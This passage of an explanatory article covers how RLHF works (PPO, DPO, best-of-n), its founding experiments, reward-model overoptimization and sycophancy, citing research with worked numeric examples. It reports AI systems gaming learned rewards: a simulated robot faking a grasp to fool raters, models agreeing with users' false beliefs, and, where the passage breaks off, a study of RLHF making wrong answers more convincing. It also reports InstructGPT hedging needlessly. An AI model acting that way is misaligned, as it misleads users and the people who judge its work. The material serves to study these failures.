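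The result also depends on how likely the base model was to give each answer. If it wrote the list only 1% of the time, training would raise this to 2.7% at λ = 1 and to 99.6% at λ = 0.1. In this idealized picture, RLHF can make a rare answer common, but an answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

### Getting there with PPO

Nobody can calculate the best policy directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Developers instead move the policy toward it by trial and error. The usual method is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games. For a chatbot, each round goes roughly like this:

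1. The policy writes a batch of answers. For InstructGPT, a batch was 512.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the software subtracts the penalty, λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)).
3. Another network, the value function, estimates the reward that the policy could expect anyway. The difference between the actual and the expected reward is called the advantage.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, within a limit.
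5. The developer throws the batch away, and the updated policy writes a new one.

At the start, a policy that writes lists half the time can expect a reward of 0.5. A list earns 1, so its advantage is +0.5, and a paragraph's is −0.5. The limit in step 4 applies to the ratio between an action's new probability and its probability when the policy wrote the batch. With the typical setting of 0.2, training gains nothing by pushing that ratio above 1.2 for a good action or below 0.8 for a bad one. If we treat the whole answer as one action, a round would take the list from 50% to about 60%, and then the policy would have to write new answers before going further. (In a real language model the limit works token by token.)

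The limit, usually called clipping, is discussed in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026). It is needed because a batch only provides information about the policy that generated it. Developers like to reuse a batch for several updates, which can ruin the policy if there is no limit. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated-robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty. The average was negative because training on one task ended up far worse than random.

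Clipping limits the size of each step by comparing the policy with its own recent version, but the policy can still move far over many steps. The KL penalty determines where the policy should stop by comparing it with the base model. With λ = 1 again, once the policy writes lists 73% of the time, each list gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.38, and each paragraph gets 0 plus a bonus of 0.62 because paragraphs have become rarer than in the base model. Both total 0.62, so training no longer favours either format.

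PPO takes a lot of compute because the developer has to run the policy, the base model, the reward model and the value function, and generate new text throughout training.

### DPO: fitting the policy to the votes

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, uses the equation from the proof above:

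r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z

Read in this direction, the equation gives the reward for which a policy would be the best one. The term with Z looks like trouble, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. So it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − λ log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

This predicts the raters' votes from nothing but the policy and the base model. The developer can therefore train the policy directly on the pairs, with the same kind of loss as before:

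loss = −log σ(λ log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − λ log(π(loser)/π₀(loser)))

Each update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, giving more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

DPO removes the separate reward model but not the amplification. To match a 73% vote, the policy itself has to make the difference inside σ about 1, the same gap the reward model had. If λ is 0.1, the difference between the two logarithms has to be about 10. That multiplies the odds by 22,000, so the chatbot again writes lists 99.995% of the time.

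In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO. On a task of writing positive movie reviews, it earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the base model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time. When the researchers tried both models on news articles without retraining them, DPO's summaries were preferred to human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26%.

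The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and PPO's results depend a lot on how well it is tuned. So the experiments are good evidence that DPO is competitive and much simpler, but weaker evidence that it's better in general. DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, without trying out new answers during training. This could be a disadvantage, given what happened in Pong when the comparisons came only from the start, although Pong's problem arose with a separate reward model. Developers can collect new pairs from the updated policy and run DPO again, but then they have to sample more answers and pay raters to compare them.

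### Best-of-n: choosing without retraining

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which does not train the base model any further. The model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

The answer chosen by best-of-n beats a fresh answer from the base model n/(n + 1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4, because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this win rate is an upper limit. Researchers had often given the KL divergence, which measures how far best-of-n moves from the base model, as log(n) − (n − 1)/n, but the paper proved that this is also only an upper limit.

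In the coffee stain example with n = 4, the user gets a list unless all four answers are paragraphs, so lists appear 94% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.46, less than the 0.64 the formula gives. Fifteen samples are enough to raise the share of lists above 99.995%.

Best-of-n ignores how far apart the candidates' scores are. It would produce just as many lists if only 51% of raters preferred them, as long as the reward model scored the list slightly higher. Soft best-of-n instead picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) presents theory and experiments in which the soft version does better under some conditions when the reward model is flawed.

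| Method | Separate reward model | New answers during training | Cost for each user request |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | One answer |
| DPO | No | No | One answer |
| Best-of-n | Yes | The policy isn't trained | n answers |

The last column shows what limits best-of-n. In Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment, it only roughly matched DPO, and it needed up to 128 answers per request to do so. Best-of-n is useful for testing a reward model, but running a chatbot this way takes a lot of computation.

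### What human feedback bought in the founding experiments

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested whether people's choices could replace a reward function. They took eight simulated-robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had a score, hid the score from the learning program, and used it only to measure the results. For most tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared clips lasting one or two seconds. Each choice took them three to five seconds.

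On the robot tasks, 700 choices were enough for the program to come close to one that trained on the real score. With a four-legged robot called Ant, human choices worked better than simulated choices based on the real score, apparently because raters were told to prefer robots that were standing upright. The Atari games took 5,500 choices each, and the results were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the standard method because raters rewarded any progress toward passing another car, while a program exploring at random seldom passed one. In Q*bert, the program never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each result with human raters came from a single training run, so small differences don't mean much.

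The method's main advantage here was needing little human feedback. People judged less than 1% of what the program did, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 choices cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Human feedback also made it possible to teach behavior for which no score existed. The backflip took 900 choices and less than an hour, though the researchers made those choices themselves.

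Text turned out to be harder. For OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), raters made about 60,000 judgments of summaries. They tended to prefer sentences copied whole from the original text, so the model learned to copy. The method worked as designed, but the researchers still didn't get the summaries they wanted.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the team worked much more closely with its raters and collected nearly 65,000 comparisons. The models summarized Reddit posts that already included short summaries by the posters. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback got the top score of 7 out of 7 for 45% of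 its summaries, against 20% for an imitating model of the same size and 23% for the posters. Though trained only on Reddit, it did almost as well on news articles as a model trained on news summaries.

The human-feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their lead over imitation at 6.7 billion parameters. After adjusting for length, raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the Reddit posters about 65% of the time. The comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' work, and OpenAI couldn't afford to spend as much again on high-quality demonstrations. So the experiment shows that human feedback beat imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but we don't know whether it would have beaten imitation of equally expensive ones. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model also took about 320 GPU-days (days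 of work for one specialized processor).

InstructGPT took the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Its best-known result is that raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size the lead was much bigger:

| 175-billion InstructGPT compared with | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
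| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained only on the demonstrations | 73% |

The last row is the most informative about RLHF. Nobody had trained the original GPT-3 to follow instructions, so part of the 85% reflects how often it didn't follow them at all. The imitating model had that training, and raters still preferred InstructGPT to it 73% of the time. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

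A model that people prefer doesn't necessarily know more. The small InstructGPT, which had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, did slightly worse on a test of truthful answers than a GPT-3 model of its own size, though the larger versions did improve on truthfulness. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language. But they were no less biased, and they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for it, because they were better at following instructions.

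InstructGPT also learned unwanted habits, such as hedging too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that this could not be predicted accurately and listed several factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what the model knows. Raters may have therefore preferred answers that hedged, which would have taught the reward model to score hedging highly and InstructGPT to do more of it.

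After reinforcement learning, the model also did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Raising λ didn't fully fix this. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked better, though some losses remained. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. For OpenAI's customers at the time, RLHF improved answers with far less computing than building a bigger model would have taken.

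### Human feedback in post-training today

As of 2026, RLHF is one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey still starts with the 2022 recipe of demonstrations, a reward model and PPO, and presents DPO as the best-known alternative. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's appeal to its simplicity and more stable training.

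The source of the reward has changed more. Two of the RLHF extensions that Liu and colleagues discuss change it: AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater, often using criteria written by people, and rewards that a program can check. The optimization step works the same way with any of these sources because it only needs a number. If a program gives 1 point for a correct sum and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/λ), just as it does for a list that scores 1 point more than a paragraph. With the sum, though, there is no 27% preference for the lower-scoring answer, at least if the program checks the right thing.

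Developers can combine program-checked rewards for mathematics and code with learned rewards for helpfulness, as DeepSeek did for R1. Human comparisons matter most for qualities such as tone, tact, level of detail, and whether to use a list, because no program can look up the right answer. People also differ on these matters for good reasons, so this is where a small λ is most likely to make the majority's taste everyone's default.

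## What happens when a model is optimised too far against a learned reward

A small λ only makes sense if the reward model is accurate on the answers it scores highest, and those answers are often unlike any that people compared. Suppose the numbered list for the coffee stain has five steps, and raters usually prefer five steps to two. A reward model could learn that more steps are better and give an even higher score to a list of forty. Any rater who saw that list would reject it, but the policy is trained on the reward model's scores, so the learned reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Raising the learned reward past the point where real quality stops improving is called overoptimization.

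### Where the scores go wrong

A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons still has to score any text that a policy might write, and many scoring rules fit the same votes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) points out that more than one rule can fit even unlimited data.

Some of the resulting error is just noise, and noise alone wouldn't make answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out what happens if a score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a bell curve:

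real gain = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better, on average, but a higher score still means a better answer. Quality falls only if something else goes wrong. Most likely, the scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers people compared. Gao and colleagues use length as their example, having seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

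Length is the best-documented of these surface cues. *A Long Way to Go*, a 2023 study of three datasets, found that RLHF depended on longer responses "to a surprising extent". According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), RLHF greatly amplifies a slight tilt toward length already in the preference data, much as a small λ turns a 73% majority into near certainty. Reward models also favor overconfidence, agreement with the user and invented supporting details. Some respond to the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) attributes only about 1% of the variation in how reward models rank answers to this effect, but 4% to 16% for individual models.

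A reward model is right to favor length if raters want longer answers, so researchers look for pairs where a cue such as length favors one answer and people prefer the other. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers that isolate one cue at a time, and found that preference models went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with 50% for random choice. The pairs were built to expose the problem, so the error rate on ordinary pairs should be lower. *BiasReducer* (2026) took its test cases from real votes in which the person rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, so a reward model that only measured length would get all of them wrong.

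Several cues tend to occur together, and *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting the scores for one of them, such as length, redirects the optimization to the rest.

### An experiment without raters

To see where quality turns down, a researcher would need people to judge outputs at many points in many training runs. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, avoided the expense by letting a large reward model stand in for the people:

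1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those choices.
3. The researchers optimized against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.
4. Along the way they scored the answers with the gold model, which played no part in the optimization.

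The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, these curves fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The base model's score is 0. The number a describes how quickly quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Gao and colleagues fitted both numbers separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000 accurately. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to results they had already seen.

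The results below use the best-of-n formula with made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25. KL divergence is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Quality peaks at about 150 samples. Drawing 22,000 would give answers no better than drawing six. At d = 4, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the answers are no better than the base model's.

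With the same a and b, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e³, or about 20, which is a KL divergence of about 400 nats. The comparison is loose because the real values of a and b differ between the methods. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

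DPO has no separate reward model, but the quality of its output also declines when it is optimized too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality, and the curve that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning fitted them well. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. The decline can start before the first pass through the training data is complete, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

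### Bigger reward models and more comparisons

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, b fell smoothly as the reward model got bigger. Under reinforcement learning, a hardly changed. If a bigger reward model lowered b from 0.25 to 0.2 in the example above, the best-of-n score would peak at d = 2.5 instead of d = 2, and the peak score would rise from 1 to 1.25. The developer could then use about 1,400 samples instead of 150 before quality started to fall.

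More comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but training on the same ones four times brought none.

A larger policy gained less from optimization but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence, though we might have expected a more capable model to exploit the proxy faster. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They also warned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

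They didn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. Their argument starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Even perfect comparisons therefore can't lead to anything better than the best of those 2M, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. A KL budget of K sets a similar limit of √(2K). Together these give

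gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K is larger than the data term, moving further from the base model can't raise the ceiling, and it gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

The formula implies that additional comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score grew slowly, in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, though, plain log M fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the experiment is much better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. It also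 tested only ways of selecting among answers that a fixed model had already written, with no human raters and no trained policy.

### Stopping early or staying close

The simplest remedy is to stop near the peak. This avoids the decline but doesn't improve the reward model, so in the example the score can never exceed 1. It's also hard to know when to stop, because the learned reward keeps rising past the peak and a developer can't see the turn without fresh human judgments of the policy's current output. Casper and colleagues suggest two warning signs that are easier to measure, the KL divergence and growing disagreement among several reward models.

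Aouad and colleagues' formula gives a rough rule for moving the stopping point. K should grow with log M, or by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons. The rule is less useful for finding the first stopping point, which depends on p, and nobody knows p for a real chatbot.

A stronger KL penalty has much the same effect as stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base model, whatever the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. The penalty can also reduce performance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar setup but made 25% of the gold model's labels wrong to imitate disagreement among raters. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of λ = 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which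 left the policy significantly worse than it could have been.

A KL penalty can also fail completely. Suppose that one in a million of the base model's answers is gibberish that the reward model mistakenly scores at 1,000,000. A policy could write this gibberish once in every thousand answers and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by about 1,000, but its KL divergence would be only 0.006 nats, so the penalty would be far smaller than the gain at any ordinary λ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this kind of failure is possible when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors followed a bell curve, a one-in-a-million error would be less than five standard deviations from the mean, and the same policy would gain almost nothing.

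Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of existing reward models were consistent with light tails, so this catastrophic failure seems unlikely with those models. The ordinary decline, however, happened with every size of proxy that Gao and colleagues tried.

### Asking several reward models

An unusual error in one reward model may not appear in others. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying the random starting values and the order of the data, and tried three ways of combining their scores. The table applies each method to two invented answers, a decent one and one that a single reward model scores too highly.

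| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Fools one model | 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 |

Only the average still picks the wrong answer. In the experiments, the two more cautious rules prevented overoptimization under best-of-n, even with 12,500 samples and a quarter of the labels wrong, but the average did not. All three methods produced better final answers than a single reward model. Under PPO, the cautious rules only reduced overoptimization, but adding a penalty of λ = 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, stopped it with no notable loss of quality.

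*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble in which several scoring layers share one network. It takes less computing than a full ensemble of separate reward models and gives similar results.

A more serious limitation is that reward models can make the same mistake. If all five learned from comparisons in which longer answers usually won, all five may score the forty-step list highly, and neither the lowest score nor the variance will reveal the mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that persisted for this reason. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs, since those members had less in common, but some shared errors remained. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, independent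 errors average out and the policy converges on whatever bias the members share.

### Going back to the raters

New comparisons can correct shared errors of this kind. If the policy starts writing forty-step lists, raters see them and choose the other responses, so the next reward model scores such lists lower.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives an idealized estimate of the benefit. Suppose that a developer splits a distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and that every round starts again at the favorable beginning of the curve. The total is then

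k × (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

so the extra gain is b·d·log k. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 20, four rounds would raise the score from about 5 to about 12. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up, and Gao and colleagues left both assumptions to be tested.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold model in place of human raters. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive, even when each reward model was trained only on the newest comparisons. Those later reward models had no more data than the first, so at least part of the improvement came from using fresh comparisons. Pooling the data from all the rounds worked best, but each reward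 model then took more compute to train than the last.

The gains mostly flattened out after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four. Restarting from the base model each round was the most reliable choice, while policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor often failed to recover. Casper and colleagues describe how errors can become entrenched when features with inflated scores take over the policy's outputs. The alternatives disappear, so raters can no longer vote for them. Collecting new labels too often partly wastes them, while collecting them too rarely gives the policy time to drift to where the scores are unreliable.

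*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much fresh comparisons help DPO. To reduce the error to ε, a learner with a fixed dataset needs a number of comparisons that grows as 1/ε² in the worst case, while for one that keeps sampling from its current policy, the number grows as log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, these factors are 10,000 and about 5. Each update makes good answers more common in the next batch, so the next comparisons are more informative. The proof assumes a simplified kind of policy and votes that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the real advantage could be much smaller.

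All this takes raters' time, and some researchers have tried to update the reward model without raters. In Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), *The Flip Side of RLHF*, the reward model scores the policy's latest answers, compares each score with its expected score for that prompt, and trains on the clear successes and failures. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the policy improved too. But the labels come from the reward model's own scores, so if it overrates long answers, it will probably label them as successes. Correcting this requires an outside judge, such as a person or perhaps a stronger model.

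### Which limits are fundamental

Casper and colleagues sorted 23 problems with RLHF into two groups. They call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They describe the distinction as soft.

| Part of RLHF | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Choosing good raters; raters' harmful opinions; sabotage; careless mistakes; information hidden from raters; skewed data | Tasks too hard for people to judge; people can be misled; good data is costly; richer feedback takes more effort |
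| Reward model | Testing it properly | A person's values are hard to express as a reward; one reward can't represent a diverse society; wrong generalization from correct labels; reward hacking |
| Policy | Difficult training; vulnerability to attacks; biases from the base model; loss of variety | Failures in new situations despite correct rewards; incentives to seek power |
| Reward model and policy together | Each changes the data the other depends on; timing of new labels | None |

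Later work mostly supports calling careless mistakes tractable, at least when they are random. Aouad and colleagues randomly changed a third of their labels, and quality still grew with data in roughly the same way. The way the policy and reward model change each other's data also looks tractable, given how much Wolf and colleagues gained from fresh comparisons. The evidence on skewed data is less encouraging. Casper and colleagues expected better curation to help, but two years later *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* still found surface cues unevenly distributed between the answers people chose and those they rejected.

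Calling reward hacking "fundamental" can mislead. Casper and colleagues' stated reason for the term is only that hacking will always be possible while the reward model is imperfect. The errors that ensembles share and the overoptimization left after Wolf and colleagues' fourth round both fit that claim. But the damage depends on the reward model, the data and how far the developer optimizes against the reward model, and Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization in some of their tests, so a developer can manage reward hacking without giving up RLHF.

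The claim that RLHF cannot represent a diverse society depends on what counts as RLHF. Casper and colleagues define it as collecting feedback, modeling rewards and optimizing a policy, and a developer could do all three with a separate reward model for each group of users. They concede that the difficulty applies to AI alignment in general.

The simulations can't test whether people misjudge hard tasks or fall for misleading answers, because the gold model is right by definition.

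## What happens when the people judging are mistaken

In OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it won people's approval by holding its gripper between the camera and the object. OpenAI concluded that the method is only as good as the evaluators' intuition about which behavior looks correct.

A reward model that predicted the evaluators' approval perfectly would have given a real grasp and a fake one the same score. Training then favors whichever is easier, and it's easier to put a gripper in front of a camera than to pick something up. Ensembles of reward models wouldn't have helped, since they only bring the learned reward closer to what people approve of. The white lines OpenAI added to the scene worked because they changed what people approved of.

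### How a mild preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

A chatbot can win undeserved approval just by agreeing with people. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace how raters' choices lead a model to behave this way. They count an answer as sycophantic if the user has signaled a false belief and the answer endorses it.

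Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the Great Wall of China is the only building visible from the Moon. (It isn't visible from there.) The base model goes along with the mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. When raters see one answer of each kind, they pick the endorsing answer 60% of the time, perhaps because it sounds friendlier, or because some of them believe it too. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% majority means a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, between the two scores. The solution of the KL-penalized objective then gives

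odds of endorsing = (20/80) × exp(0.4/λ)

| KL penalty weight λ | How often the chatbot endorses the mistake |
|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 93% |

This is the same amplification that turned a 73% vote for lists into lists almost every time. The difference is that the outvoted raters here were right, rather than just having different tastes.

In reality, not all endorsing answers get the same score. Shapira and colleagues' general result covers this case:

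change in endorsement = Cov(A, exp(r/λ)) / Z

A is 1 for an answer that endorses the mistake and 0 for one that doesn't, r is the answer's score, and Z is the average of exp(r/λ). (The paper writes β for 1/λ.) The average and the covariance are both taken over the base model's answers. RLHF makes endorsement more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when exp(r/λ) is larger on average for endorsing answers than for correcting ones. Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule that uses an answer's rank among the base model's answers instead of its score.

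The same equation can be written as

change in endorsement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is how often the base model endorses the mistake, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/λ) for endorsing and correcting answers. If the base model almost never endorses the mistake, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively protected. That depends on λ, though. With the same gap of 0.4, a base model that endorsed the mistake only 1% of the time would do so 7% of the time at λ = 0.2 and 36% of the time at λ = 0.1.

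When optimization is weak, the direction of change depends only on the reward gap, which is the average score of endorsing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap equals the log odds that a rater picks the endorsing answer, averaged over all pairs of one endorsing and one correcting answer.

One group of answers can win most of its comparisons with another and still have lower average log odds. Suppose nine out of ten endorsing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the tenth is silly and wins only 1%. Endorsing answers then win 54% of the votes, but their average score is about 0.1 lower than that of the corrections. With extremely weak optimization (λ = 20), endorsement would fall very slightly. At λ = 0.1, it would rise from 20% to about 93%, because training drops the silly answers and keeps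 the popular ones. The gap in average scores can therefore mislead about the effect of training at the settings developers use (InstructGPT's λ was 0.02).

To see whether real reward models have such gaps, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions with known answers and added pressure from the user. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In another, the user disputes the chatbot's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

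Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts. But when the researchers applied best-of-n to the prompts where answers endorsing a mistake had scored higher, the chatbot endorsed more mistakes as n grew, while on the other prompts it endorsed fewer. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version before reinforcement learning.

These experiments are good evidence that a tilted reward changes behavior in the predicted direction. They are weaker evidence about where the tilt comes from, because they measured reward models and not the human votes used to train them. That part of the argument relies on a proof that assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores. Shapira and colleagues do cite a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the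 user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since that person may share the mistake. If so, developers could reduce sycophancy by having other people judge the answers.

It's hard to say how much developers have reduced sycophancy. The reward models in these tests are public, and companies may use better ones for their own products. But Shapira and colleagues cite 2025 research that still found sycophancy in frontier systems, and OpenAI blamed an overemphasis on short-term feedback for a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The 30% to 40% figure can't be compared directly with tests of finished chatbots, because it is the share of prompts on which a reward model favors the mistake, not how often a chatbot makes it.

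### Penalizing agreement

If the reward favors agreement too much, a developer can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected reward

r − c × A

on prompts that signal a false belief, where c = λ log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the Great Wall example, c is 0.4 for any λ, exactly canceling the raters' tilt, so the chatbot goes back to endorsing the mistake 20% of the time. The researchers prove that, of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the base model, this one is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would produce. A clear correction still gains on a muddled one, for example, just as it would without the penalty.

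The penalty only stops RLHF from making things worse, so the 20% that was there before remains. Calculating a separate c for every prompt is impractical, so the paper suggests one value for all prompts. A single value can only keep sycophancy down on average. For example, a penalty of 0.4 would be too small for a mistake that 70% of raters endorse, and larger than necessary for one that splits them evenly.

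The bigger difficulty is detecting agreement, because the software has to recognize that the user holds a false belief, which may be only implied, and that the answer supports it. If the detector misses subtle endorsements, training will favor them. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this risk and haven't tested their exact penalty. They do cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

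### Wrong answers that became more convincing

A model can also earn undeserved approval by making its mistakes harder to spot. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF leads models to do this, using human judges and two tasks with known correct answers.

On the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 received a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens, with two possible answers. It had to choose one and argue for it. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. On the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to difficult problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

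Wen and colleagues trained the models with PPO on three different rewards:

- For reading, one reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question.
- A second reward model for reading learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models.
- For programming, there weren't enough human judgments to train a reward model, so a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, people had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests.

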